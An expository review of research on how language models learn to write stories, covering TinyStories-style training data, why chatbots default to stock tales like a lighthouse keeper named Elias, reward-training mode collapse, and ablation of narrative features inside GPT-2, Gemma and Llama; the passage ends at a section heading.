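All four models had evidently learned that a character in trouble gets help and says thank you, but they differed in how well they applied this to Lucy's situation. Even the best continuation has the ranger lift her "off the ladder" after it had fallen, yet GPT-4 gave the story 9 out of 10 for consistency, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model has kept track of every fact. The score may also partly reflect how closely a story resembles those that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write, since these models wrote the training data and GPT-4 did the grading.

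Eldan and Li also tested whether a model could follow a combination of instructions it hadn't seen in training. They removed all training examples whose instructions combined a plot summary with a list of required words. In the example they show, a model with 33 million weights still followed both instructions. They compared generated stories with the training set and concluded that the models weren't just repeating memorised text.

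### Changing the training stories

Several later projects used different training stories. For *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025), Patil, Inamdar and colleagues trained models on simple stories in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. In Hindi and Bengali, models with 4 to 10 million weights had good grammar. Stories became noticeably more complete at 19 to 27 million, and good scores for context and creativity required 41 to 73 million. They compare this to how children learn language, but they tested finished models of different sizes, and a single model may not learn these skills in the same order. They also found that new stories written by a chatbot were 15% to 30% better as training data than translations of TinyStories. The reason could be more natural language rather than better plots.

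*Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of narrative content. It mentions preliminary experiments in which models trained on stories were better at continuing a story and keeping characters consistent than models trained on mixed web text. This advantage, too, may come partly from the stories' simpler vocabulary.

In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues found that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time". For each story in their own dataset, SimpleStories, they gave GPT-4o-mini a topic, a theme, a style, a narrative feature and instructions for how to begin. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appeared in only 7.5% of the resulting stories.

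The difference in variety also affected the models' weights. Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on each dataset and looked for unusually strong links from one token to the next. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link was from the start of the text to "once". The SimpleStories model had fewer such links between whole words. Pretraining alone can thus give a model a strong tendency to use a stock opening from its training data.

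Their models also wrote better stories than a larger model trained on TinyStories, but the data may not be the main reason. They had designed a new tokenizer as well, which alone raised the coherence score by 26.7 points on a 100-point scale compared with GPT-2's tokenizer.

The theme of each story in SimpleStories was fixed before GPT-4o-mini wrote it, much like the kind of story in the example of the quest and the tragedy. A model trained on SimpleStories has to infer the theme from the text. In a further experiment, Finke and colleagues trained probes to predict a story's topic, theme, style and narrative feature from the models' hidden states. For all but the smallest model, the probes did better than GPT-4o-mini did when it read the stories and guessed. GPT-4o-mini got the topic right in 49% of cases, but the theme in only 22.5%.

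This is good evidence that learning to predict the next word can give a model information about the kind of story, in a form that a probe can detect. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini was uneven, since only the probes were trained on labelled examples. Like any probe result, this also leaves open whether the models used the information.

Researchers could use the features in TinyStories to test more directly what the training stories contribute. One version of the dataset lists these features for each story, including whether its prompt asked for a bad ending. Researchers could train one model on all the stories and another on an equally large set without bad endings, keeping the tokenizer and the network the same. If only the first model could then write a story in which a character's misfortunes continue to the end, the examples of bad endings would have made it able to write one, not just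 more likely to. If both could, a model would be able to learn to write a tragedy from the setbacks in happier stories.

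## Why chatbots return to the same default story

In October 2023, Benzon gave ChatGPT the one-word prompt "story" twenty times, ten times in one conversation and once in each of ten new ones. In nineteen of the stories, the main character ventures into the world and learns something that benefits the community back home. Seven of the main characters were called Elara, including five from the separate conversations, where ChatGPT had no access to the names it had already used.

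Benzon inferred that this kind of story is an abstraction over all the stories ChatGPT had encountered in training, though he added that post-training had presumably affected which stories it tells. The default had been different in March 2023, when he reported in the Language Log post *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk* that the prompt "Tell me a story" kept producing stories with a hero called Jack, a beanstalk and a giant. Both the prompt and the version of ChatGPT had changed by October, so we can't tell which change replaced Jack with Elara. But neither should have mattered so much if the default story were an abstraction over all the stories in the training data.

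A larger experiment found a plot much like the one in Benzon's nineteen stories. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* used gpt-4o-mini to generate 11,800 stories, fifty for each of 236 countries. In a typical story, the protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. The Norwegian stories add forest spirits, and in one story for Ghana, a traditional dance festival draws young people back from their phones. Naming a country changed the local details far more than the plot, although the researchers closely read only the stories for selected countries.

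### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to trace such a default back to the training data. They sent five open requests, such as "Write a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3, repeating each request 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words. These are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one place, "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

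The models' stories have lighthouses in common more than character names. Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's. Claude hardly uses any of these names, but it mentions lighthouses more often than the other models.

If a default story were an average of human fiction, its typical words should be common in fiction. Hamilton and Mimno checked this with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, and with the training data of OLMo 3, which is public. The table shows how often some of the words occur per million words:

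| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in the novels. Amateur fiction doesn't explain the words either, since only 235 of 272,600 human stories from a Reddit forum mention a lighthouse. The names are more common in the post-training stories than in the other human or training texts, but still much rarer there than in the generated stories.

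Post-training has several stages, and the share of stories with at least one of the eleven words rises from one to the next:

| Stage | Stories | With one of the words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference data | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

These counts add up to 3,010 stories, while the paper's text gives 3,053. Either figure is about 4% of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, so the difference doesn't affect the argument.

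Hamilton and Mimno conclude that OLMo learned its default from these few stories. That is plausible, but they didn't train a version of OLMo without those stories to see whether the lighthouse would disappear. Their figure for the preference data also covers only accepted answers, while this stage trains a model on pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. If lighthouses are just as common in the rejected stories, training on the pairs would do little to make the model favour them.

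The 4% also covers stories written for any kind of request. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, so they probably answer quite specific prompts. Lighthouse keepers could be much more common in replies to open requests like "Write a story", and that share would matter most for the default story.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are frequent in the post-training stories. A lighthouse keeper called Elias would then be a safe choice. They haven't tested this. Even if it is right, it explains only why the models avoid certain stories, not why they choose the lighthouse keeper over something just as safe, such as a baker in a mountain village.

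### How a small preference can dominate

A story type doesn't have to be common before reward training to be common afterwards. Reward training typically looks for the probabilities π that maximise the average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model π_0:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_0)

Here r(y) is the reward for story y, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, no small shift of probability from one story to another can improve J. This requires log(π(y) / π_0(y)) to equal r(y) / β plus a constant that is the same for every story. The solution is therefore

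π(y) = π_0(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times the exponential of the reward.

Suppose that 0.1% of a model's stories are about lighthouse keepers, and that these earn a slightly higher reward than all the others, which earn equal rewards. With an advantage of 7β, the weight of the lighthouse stories is 0.001 × e^7 = 1.097, compared with 0.999 for everything else. Their new share is 1.097 / 2.096, or about 52%. Other advantages give these shares:

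| Reward advantage, in units of β | Share after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5.2% |
| 6 | 28.8% |
| 7 | 52.3% |
| 8 | 74.9% |
| 10 | 95.7% |

This calculation is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the reward advantage of lighthouse stories, and an advantage of 7β gives a share close to the observed 51.2% only with a starting share of 0.1%, which is also invented. Real training may also stop well before it reaches the maximum. But the calculation shows that a small difference in reward can cause a large change in behaviour. If β is 0.1, an advantage of 0.7 is enough to raise the share of lighthouse stories from 0.1% to about half. With the same advantage, doubling β to 0.2 would raise it to only 3.2%.

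Researchers disagree about whether the penalty protects variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model's output narrows to a few options, because any option that had some probability before training keeps some. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the objective itself reduces diversity, whichever training algorithm is used. Both results can hold because they use different standards. A story type that falls from 10% to one in a million meets the first paper's standard, since it still has some probability, but a user will almost never see it.

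GX-Chen et al. include cases in which all the good answers earn the same reward. Equal rewards don't even out the probabilities, because the formula leaves the ratio between two stories unchanged when their rewards are equal. A story that was nine times as likely as another remains nine times as likely, even if a reader would value them equally.

### A preference for familiar text

One proposal for where a reward advantage could come from is that human raters like what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the reward as

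r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_0(y)

plus noise. The first term is the real quality of the answer, and α measures how much raters favour text that the original model finds likely. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured typicality.

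Putting this reward into the formula for the maximum gives

π(y) ∝ π_0(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several stories are equally good, γ has the same effect as lowering the temperature: the likeliest stories become likelier still.

Typicality bias could favour a stock story, such as the lighthouse one, over a large and varied group of alternatives. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so a rare text can't overtake a common one. But a *type* of story consists of many texts, and a repetitive type can overtake a more common but varied one. Suppose a model tells one fixed story 10% of the time and each of ninety other stories 1% of the time. With γ = 3, the fixed story rises to 92%, although the other ninety together were originally nine times as common. Whether this happened with Elias depends on how repetitive the lighthouse stories already were before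 reward training, which Hamilton and Mimno didn't measure.

The evidence for typicality bias isn't specific to fiction. Raters may have preferred typical answers because they were clearer, which a correctness rating doesn't measure. Not all post-training narrows a model's output, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised training can make a model's answers too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

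*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from OLMo 3 after supervised training, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. The version with only supervised training wrote the least uniform stories of the ten models tested, and the two later versions wrote more uniform ones. This is consistent with preferences or rewards making stories more alike, but even the earliest version's stories were much more alike than those of human authors. The base model did not write coherent stories in this setup and was left out, so the study can't show how much of the sameness was there before post-training.

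### Sameness under more detailed prompts

A stock answer to "Write a story" may not be surprising, since the request gives a chatbot so little to work with. But stories also repeat each other when the prompt supplies a situation. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", in which a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In 100 continuations, GPT-4 never wrote anything like this. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 continuations and the second right in 18, and 16 continuations mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

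To measure such echoes, Xu and colleagues cut a story into short segments. At each earlier point j in the story, a model writes 20 alternative continuations, and GPT-4 checks what proportion p_ij of them contain a plot element like the one in segment i. The segment's *Sui Generis* score is a weighted average:

SG_i = − Σ_j λ^j log p_ij / Σ_j λ^j, with λ = 0.9

A high score means the element is rare. The score is 0.69 if half of the continuations contain the element every time, and 3.0 if one in twenty does. The weights λ^j make an echo count for more when the model produced it from less of the story.

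On 100 prompts from Reddit and television episode summaries, human stories scored much higher than GPT-4's and Llama 3's. When GPT-4 wrote the alternatives for Llama 3's stories, their scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, whereas human stories scored over 6 points higher than Llama 3's. So the two models repeat each other's plots almost as much as their own. The scores also correlated with how surprising four readers found the segments (0.55), which suggests the measure captures something readers notice.

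The size of the gap is hard to interpret. Segments with no echo seem to receive a fixed score of 13.82, the value for a probability of one in a million, so the score jumps sharply between one echo in twenty and none. The alternative continuations also always come from a model, so a high score for a human story means that the models wouldn't have written it, not that other people wouldn't have.

Thennal D K and Hatzel also compared human stories with each other. They used 44 prompts from Reddit and asked which of two stories had a narrative closer to that of a third. A program made most of these judgments, and it agreed with people 82% of the time on a sample of 100. When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the third story, it was judged closer in 62.6% to about 90% of cases, depending on the model. When the third story was written by a human, the human candidate was judged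 closer in only 30.8% of cases.

The figure for human stories is below 50%, so a typical human story is closer to a chatbot's version than to another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel explain this by a "mean" narrative, just as towns around a lake can each be closer to an island in the middle than to one another. This supports a weak form of Benzon's idea, since the large models' stories seem to lie near the middle of what people write for a given prompt, but the lighthouse shows that it can't be the whole explanation.

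Character names are easier to count than plots. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German from 20 models, each story built around five given pictures or words. They measured the probability that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

SR = Σ_i c_i (c_i − 1) / (N (N − 1))

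where c_i is the number of characters with name i and N is the total number of characters. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six names are all different, SR is 12 / 90, or 13.3%. With ordinary prompts, the models averaged 7.3%, and a model's favourite name made up more than a fifth of its characters. Popularity among parents doesn't explain this. Leo leads both lists in French, but it accounts for 16.6% of the generated characters and 0.7% of births.

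### Getting past the default

If a chatbot repeats a story because it has learned no others, instructions shouldn't help much, but tests have given mixed results. Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model not to use the twenty names it used most. Other names then became common, such as Hemlock in stories by Gemma, and the share of real first names in the English stories fell from 52% to 20%. The researchers call this a displacement of the problem, but the ban also partly worked, since the probability of a shared name fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%. A general request to avoid clichéd names had no clear effect, and neither did letting the model reason before it wrote.

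A more elaborate method worked better. The model wrote its story with blanks for the names and then proposed five sets of names, each with a probability. A program counted how often each name had appeared in earlier stories and picked the most probable set that contained no overused names. This reduced the probability of a shared name to 0.4%, while the proportion of real names stayed closer to its original level. The models could evidently produce a wide range of suitable names but had no record of which ones they had used in other conversations.

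Zhang and colleagues use a similar method for whole texts, asking the model for several answers with a probability for each instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When they asked models to name a US state, the models kept answering California or Texas. But the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for a list of states were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

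According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), this gap between describing and choosing begins in the scores for the next token. On prompts that called for an even spread over several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. The favoured option's score was sometimes more than 14 points ahead, which means odds of over a million to one at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 2 halves that lead, but the odds are still about 1,100 to one.

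Plots seem to be harder to vary than names. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible, but the results were still much more similar to each other than to human stories. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 had a considerable effect only on the version of OLMo with supervised training alone. Thennal D K and Hatzel didn't test the prompt from Zhang and colleagues, whose measure of diversity doesn't compare plots with those of human authors. So it is unclear whether that prompt produces different plots or mostly different wording and subject matter.

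### What a default story reveals

A default story shows roughly how likely a model is to tell that kind of story in reply to a particular prompt, but it gives little evidence about whether the model can tell other kinds. By March 2023, Benzon had collected over 100 stories for two open prompts, and none was sad, but ChatGPT wrote a sad story when he asked for one. If 3% of its stories for the open prompts had been sad, the probability of seeing none in 100 would have been 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the true rate was probably below 3%.

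We also can't infer what was in the training data from a default story. In the formula for reward training, the final probability depends on both the original probability and the reward. A share of 52% could come from a starting share of 0.1% and a reward advantage of 7β, or from a starting share of 52% and no advantage. Benzon's inference assumes something like the second case. Lighthouses are rare in fiction, so that case is unlikely for Elias, but it remains possible for the more general plot of leaving home and returning with something useful, which nobody has traced in the same way.

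To separate the two, researchers also need the model from before reward training. Subtracting the log odds of a story type before training from its log odds afterwards gives the advantage in units of β. In the invented example, this is log(0.523 / 0.477) − log(0.001 / 0.999), or 7.0. OLMo's versions are public, so researchers could give each one the prompt "Write a story" a few thousand times and count the stories that include a lighthouse. They could then repeat the post-training without the 3,000 or so stories that contain the eleven words. If another stock character then replaced Elias, the removed stories would explain the name and the lighthouse, but not why the model settles on a single story.

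## Parts of the network that respond to narrative

Finding which parts of a network contribute to storytelling requires looking inside it, because counting details such as lighthouses in finished stories can't identify them. Earlier studies had trained probes to detect incoherent stories from a model's hidden states. Liu and colleagues looked for attention heads, neurons and features that respond to narrative text in three base models (GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B), then switched those components off.

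### Selecting parts by correlation

The procedure requires texts that differ in narrativity. For *NarraDetect*, Piper and Bagga (2025) collected about 13,500 five-sentence passages from eighteen genres. Eleven genres are narrative, such as fairy tales, memoirs and novels. The other seven include contracts, scientific abstracts and US Supreme Court decisions. Three literature students rated 394 passages from 1 to 5 for agency, event sequencing and world building. A passage in which a man hides beside a church and watches a woman buy food averaged 5.0, while one about what it means to understand a law of nature averaged 1.2.

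For the remaining passages, Liu and colleagues averaged the ratings of three open language models, each of which correlated with the human ratings at 0.88 or higher. They used these machine-rated passages to select parts of the network, then tested those parts on the 394 passages that people had rated. A part that fitted the first set only by chance would be unlikely to pass the test.

For each passage, they recorded how much every head, neuron and feature contributed, averaged over the tokens. For a neuron or a feature, the contribution is its activity. An attention head produces a list of numbers, so they used the length of that vector, the square root of the sum of the squares. The first of their two measures is

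NVC_cont = corr(c, n)

where c is the contribution of one part to each passage, n is the passage's narrativity, and NVC stands for "narrativity value correlation". The correlation is Spearman's, which compares ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N (N² − 1))

Here N is the number of passages and d is the difference between a passage's two ranks. Suppose five passages rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by narrativity and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by the activity of a feature. Four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

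Liu and colleagues kept every part with a correlation of at least 0.5, a threshold they describe as a rule of thumb. They then ablated all the selected parts of one type together. For heads and neurons, they set the output to zero. For features, they subtracted the contributions of the selected set S from the hidden state at every token after the initial special one:

h′ = h − Σ_(j in S) a_j d_j

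This leaves the rest of the hidden state as it was, including anything the sparse autoencoder can't reproduce. The second measure is

NVC_loss = corr(ΔL, n)

where ΔL is the rise in a passage's average prediction loss after the ablation. A positive value means that the ablation harms prediction more in more narrative passages. For comparison, they ablated ten random sets of the same size.

### The effect on prediction loss

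| Model | Parts ablated | Number | Share of all such parts | NVC_loss | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | heads | 2 | 1.4% | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 | neurons | 2,534 | 6.9% | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | features | 695 | 0.2% | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Gemma | heads | 3 | 1.4% | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| Gemma | neurons | 3,470 | 1.4% | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Gemma | features | 2,529 | 0.6% | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama | heads | 28 | 2.7% | 0.27 | −0.06 |
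| Llama | neurons | 4,157 | 0.9% | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Llama | features | 1,211 | 0.1% | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The features have the strongest and most consistent effect, and the heads have little. Heads may still matter for narrative, because the selection would miss a head that brings in different information for a story than for a contract if the length of its output vector stays the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour certain types of parts.

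The human ratings cluster below 2 and above 4, so a high correlation might only mean that the ablation affects narrative passages more than non-narrative ones, not that the effect grows with narrativity. Suppose the ablation raises the loss more for every passage in the upper cluster than for any in the lower one, but the increase is unrelated to narrativity within each cluster. If p is the proportion of passages in the upper cluster, Spearman's correlation is then about 3p(1 − p), which is at most 0.75. The features' correlations exceed 0.75 in all three models, so their effect must also follow differences in narrativity within at least one cluster. The neurons in Gemma and Llama reach only 0.65, which a simple distinction between narrative and non-narrative text could explain.

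The contrast with random sets looks stronger than it is, because the way the features were chosen partly guarantees it. Liu and colleagues chose features that are more active in narrative passages, so subtracting them removes more from the model's hidden states for a novel than for a contract. That alone could harm the model's performance on the novel more, whatever the features represent.

The random sets also have as many features as the selected ones, but fewer of them are active at a time. In each layer of the GPT-2 autoencoders, about one feature in a thousand is active at a given token (32 of about 32,000). A random set of 695 features therefore contains, on average, 0.7 active features per token across the whole network. The selected features must be active much more often, since a feature that is inactive in nearly every passage can't reach a correlation of 0.5 with anything. A stricter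 comparison would subtract, at every token, a random vector of the same length as the selected features' contributions. If the loss still rose more for narrative passages after the real ablation, the features' content would have to be responsible.

### Stories written without narrative features

In many of the texts that the ablated models wrote, a story turned into a readable explanation. Random damage of the right size might raise the prediction loss in the same way, but it is less likely to have this effect. Liu and colleagues combined 90 topics, such as a teacher, jealousy and brewing a magic potion, with five wordings of the request. They used each combination to request one story and one explanation, which gave 900 prompts. They left out GPT-2 because it couldn't write coherently enough. Gemma and Llama each wrote up to 128 tokens per prompt, and two language models that were not used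 in the selection rated the results.

Without any ablation, agency averaged 3.80 in Gemma's stories and 2.17 in its explanations. For Llama, the figures were 4.05 and 1.78. This table gives the average change over all 900 prompts when the researchers ablated the narrative features or random sets of features:

| Model | Features ablated | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
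| Gemma | narrative | −1.86 | −1.40 | −1.27 |
| Gemma | random | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Llama | narrative | −1.53 | −1.20 | −1.03 |
| Llama | random | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

The effect on stories alone must be larger, because explanations start close to the minimum score of 1. Gemma's explanations could lose at most 1.17 points of agency, so its stories must have lost at least 2 × 1.86 − 1.17 = 2.55 on average. By the same reasoning, agency in Llama's stories fell by at least 2.28, to 1.77 or lower, about the level of its ordinary explanations. Ablating neurons had a smaller effect (−0.67 for Gemma and −0.43 for Llama), and ablating heads had barely more effect than ablating random heads.

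Repetitive or almost empty texts can't explain the drops. Ablating the narrative features did produce more of these texts, about 13% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, compared with about 7% for both under random ablation. But when Liu and colleagues excluded the prompts that had led to them, none of the drops changed by more than 0.11 points.

They also divided the features into three groups, according to the dimension with which each feature's activity correlated most strongly, and ablated one group at a time. One prompt asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle:

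| Features ablated | Agency / events / world | What Llama wrote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 5 / 4.5 | The narrator is riding to the store, swerves when a car approaches, hits a pothole and falls off. |
| Agency | 1 / 2.5 / 2 | Repairing a bicycle takes patience, and the first step is to identify the problem. |
| Events | 4 / 2 / 3 | A boy called John has a flat tyre. He can't ride his bicycle, wants to ride it and wants to go to the park. |
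| World | 5 / 5 / 4 | The narrator gets a flat tyre while riding, is later very happy and rides home. |

Ablating the agency features produces text that reads like the start of a manual, in which no specific character repairs anything. Ablating the event features leaves a character with a problem and a desire, but he does nothing about it, at least in the published extract. In the terms of Rumelhart's grammar, he has an internal response but no overt response. Ablating the world features leaves the story almost intact.

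The researchers picked this example, but they also drew three other story prompts at random. When the prompt was about competition for water, ablating the agency features made Llama write general remarks on population growth and climate change instead of a story about a man with a desert well. Ablating the world features still left a story about a man, who was fetching water for his crops. The pattern was less clear when the prompt was about metamorphosis. Ablating the agency features made Llama repeat that transformation is a process of change, and ablating the event features made it stop before it began a story.

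### A partial match with Herman's dimensions

If Herman's three dimensions corresponded to separate parts of the network, ablating each group should mainly lower its own score. The averages over the story prompts only partly fit this:

| Model | Features ablated (number) | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | agency (1,016) | −2.48 | −1.96 | −1.60 |
| Gemma | events (549) | −1.19 | −1.55 | −0.92 |
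| Gemma | world (964) | −1.10 | −1.17 | −0.77 |
| Llama | agency (416) | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Llama | events (414) | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| Llama | world (381) | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Ablating the agency features lowers the agency score more than any other score, and ablating the event features lowers the event-sequencing score more than any other. However, the event-sequencing score drops further when the agency features are ablated than when the event features are. In Gemma this could be because the agency group is nearly twice as large, but in Llama the two groups are almost the same size. Ablating the world features has no selective effect, and it lowers the world-building score less than ablating either of the other groups does.

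The way the texts are rated may explain some of this. A text that loses its characters will tend to lose points for events too, because it is hard to sequence events clearly when nobody does anything. The criteria for world building include whether the reader can inhabit "the actions and events", and under the instructions a barely described fairy-tale kingdom can still score well. A story may therefore keep most of its world-building score without any physical description, as long as it has characters to act in its world.

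The grouping was also loose, because each feature was assigned to the dimension it correlated with most highly, even if the margin was small. In the texts Gemma generated, the activity of the event features correlated with agency at 0.84, slightly more than the activity of the agency features did (0.82). Liu and colleagues therefore claim only a partial match. They suggest that a model's "implicit theory of narrative" centres on agents, but call this interpretation tentative. If the three dimensions usually occur together in human writing, a network trained to predict that writing would gain little by representing them separately.

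### Story endings and science questions

Liu and colleagues also tested how well the ablated models understand stories, using existing benchmarks. In XStoryCloze, a model receives the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings, and it gets credit if it assigns the coherent ending a higher average probability per token. OpenBookQA, which served as the non-narrative comparison, provides a scientific fact and asks an elementary-science question that requires it. CosmosQA asks about unstated causes and effects in personal blog posts. This table shows accuracy before ablation, and then how much more accuracy changed with the narrative features ablated than with random features ablated, in percentage points:

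| Benchmark | Gemma, before | Gemma, change | Llama, before | Llama, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story completion, English | 82.7% | −9.1 | 85.0% | −6.4 |
| Blog questions (CosmosQA) | 42.6% | −2.8 | 81.2% | −1.6 |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 69.4% | +2.6 | 86.9% | −0.3 |

Ablating the narrative features lowered Gemma's science score by 0.5 points, while ablating random features lowered it by 3.1. Its positive figure for science therefore reflects a smaller drop, not an improvement in its answers.

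The gap between story completion and science questions is large partly because the two are scored differently. The story test depends on the probability of a whole sentence, but for the science questions the model only has to give the right letter the highest probability. CosmosQA also uses letters, so it is a fairer comparison with the science questions. The narrative features still matter more for CosmosQA than for science, but the difference is much smaller. The features were also selected using NarraDetect, which includes 976 short artificial stories that Piper and Bagga credit to the same 2016 paper that introduced the original English version of the story test. The features may therefore be especially suited to that kind of story.

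Ablating the features also lowered Gemma's story-completion accuracy in other languages, by 7.6 points in Russian, 5.0 in Chinese and 5.3 in Hindi, even though the researchers had selected the features using only English texts. Gemma's features therefore can't respond only to English wording, and past-tense verb forms can't explain the drop in Chinese, because Chinese verbs don't have them. In Llama, ablating the features had no clear effect outside English, but ablating the 28 heads lowered accuracy in the other three languages by 1.8 to 2.8 points more than ablating random heads. The heads may therefore contribute more to some tasks than the tests of prediction loss suggest.

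Liu and colleagues also tested the idea that a model's false statements are a kind of storytelling that fills gaps in its knowledge. If so, ablating the narrative features should make true answers relatively more probable. This happened on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with gains of 2.8 points for Gemma and 2.5 for Llama. Gemma got worse by 2.0 points on a second test, and neither model changed clearly on a third. All three tests compare the probabilities of prepared answers, so they don't show whether an ablated model would invent less when it writes freely.

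### Punctuation and other objections

Neuronpedia's automatic labels provide a rough check of what the selected features respond to. Many labels fit their feature's group. The word "personal" appears in 18% of labels for agency features and 4% for world features, while "physical" appears in 2% for agency features and 19% for world features. A Gemma feature labelled as responding to significant chronological events has a correlation of 0.71 with event sequencing. But another Gemma feature, labelled "punctuation and sentence endings", has a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, and GPT-2 and Llama both have similar features.

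Every passage in NarraDetect has five sentences, which can explain how such a feature qualifies. Most passages have about five full stops, so a feature with an activity of 1 at each full stop and 0 elsewhere averages 5/60 (0.083) in a 60-token passage and 5/200 (0.025) in a 200-token passage. Its average thus mostly measures how short the sentences are. Contracts and court decisions tend to have long sentences, so the average will correlate with narrativity even if the feature carries no information about the story.

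Near-identical punctuation features also ended up in all three groups. This isn't surprising, since autoencoders often produce many versions of the same feature. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists at least seven features whose descriptions concern sentence or clause boundaries. Small differences between their correlations would be enough to put such features in different groups.

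A punctuation feature may still reflect more than punctuation, because a network may use the hidden state at a full stop to store information about the sentence before it. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested this with short logic problems. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the hidden states at full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for the right answer. Accuracy fell sharply when those states were set to zero, but stayed high when all the others were. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, similarly found that removing commas and articles from the input lowered scores on two benchmarks. But Chauhan and colleagues found no layer in a Gemma model where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient, so the case for punctuation features is weakest for Gemma, the model with the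 feature whose correlation was 0.86.

Liu and colleagues concede that many labels are noisy, but argue that they still contain information about the three dimensions, even though they existed before the study and came from different data. To show this, they trained a simple classifier on the labels of two models and had it predict the groups of the third model's features. Its macro-F1 score was between 0.53 and 0.58, compared with 0.33 for guessing. This suggests that the groups aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from punctuation. Measuring that would require ablating the set again without the punctuation features.

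Another objection is that the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in those values. In one case, with Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, were more sensitive to the starting values, and the narrative study trained this type for both GPT-2 and Llama. A different autoencoder might therefore yield a different list of narrative features. The overall result could still hold, because two lists can describe much the same part of the hidden state with different directions. Liu and colleagues cite this criticism and say that it makes independent validation especially important, but they didn't repeat the experiment with a second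 autoencoder.

The sets are also too large to reveal a mechanism. The results could look the same if fifty of Llama's 1,211 features produced nearly all of the effect. Testing each feature separately would have taken too much computation, but a feasible way to check would be to ablate random halves of the set, then split the halves that matter most and ablate those smaller groups.

Liu and colleagues didn't test a current chatbot either. Jung and colleagues came closer with their steering experiment, because their OLMo model has 32 billion weights and has gone through post-training. Steering changed the share of events that alter relationships between characters and somewhat lowered the quality of the stories, but that share is a different property from narrativity.

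### Story structure or narrative style

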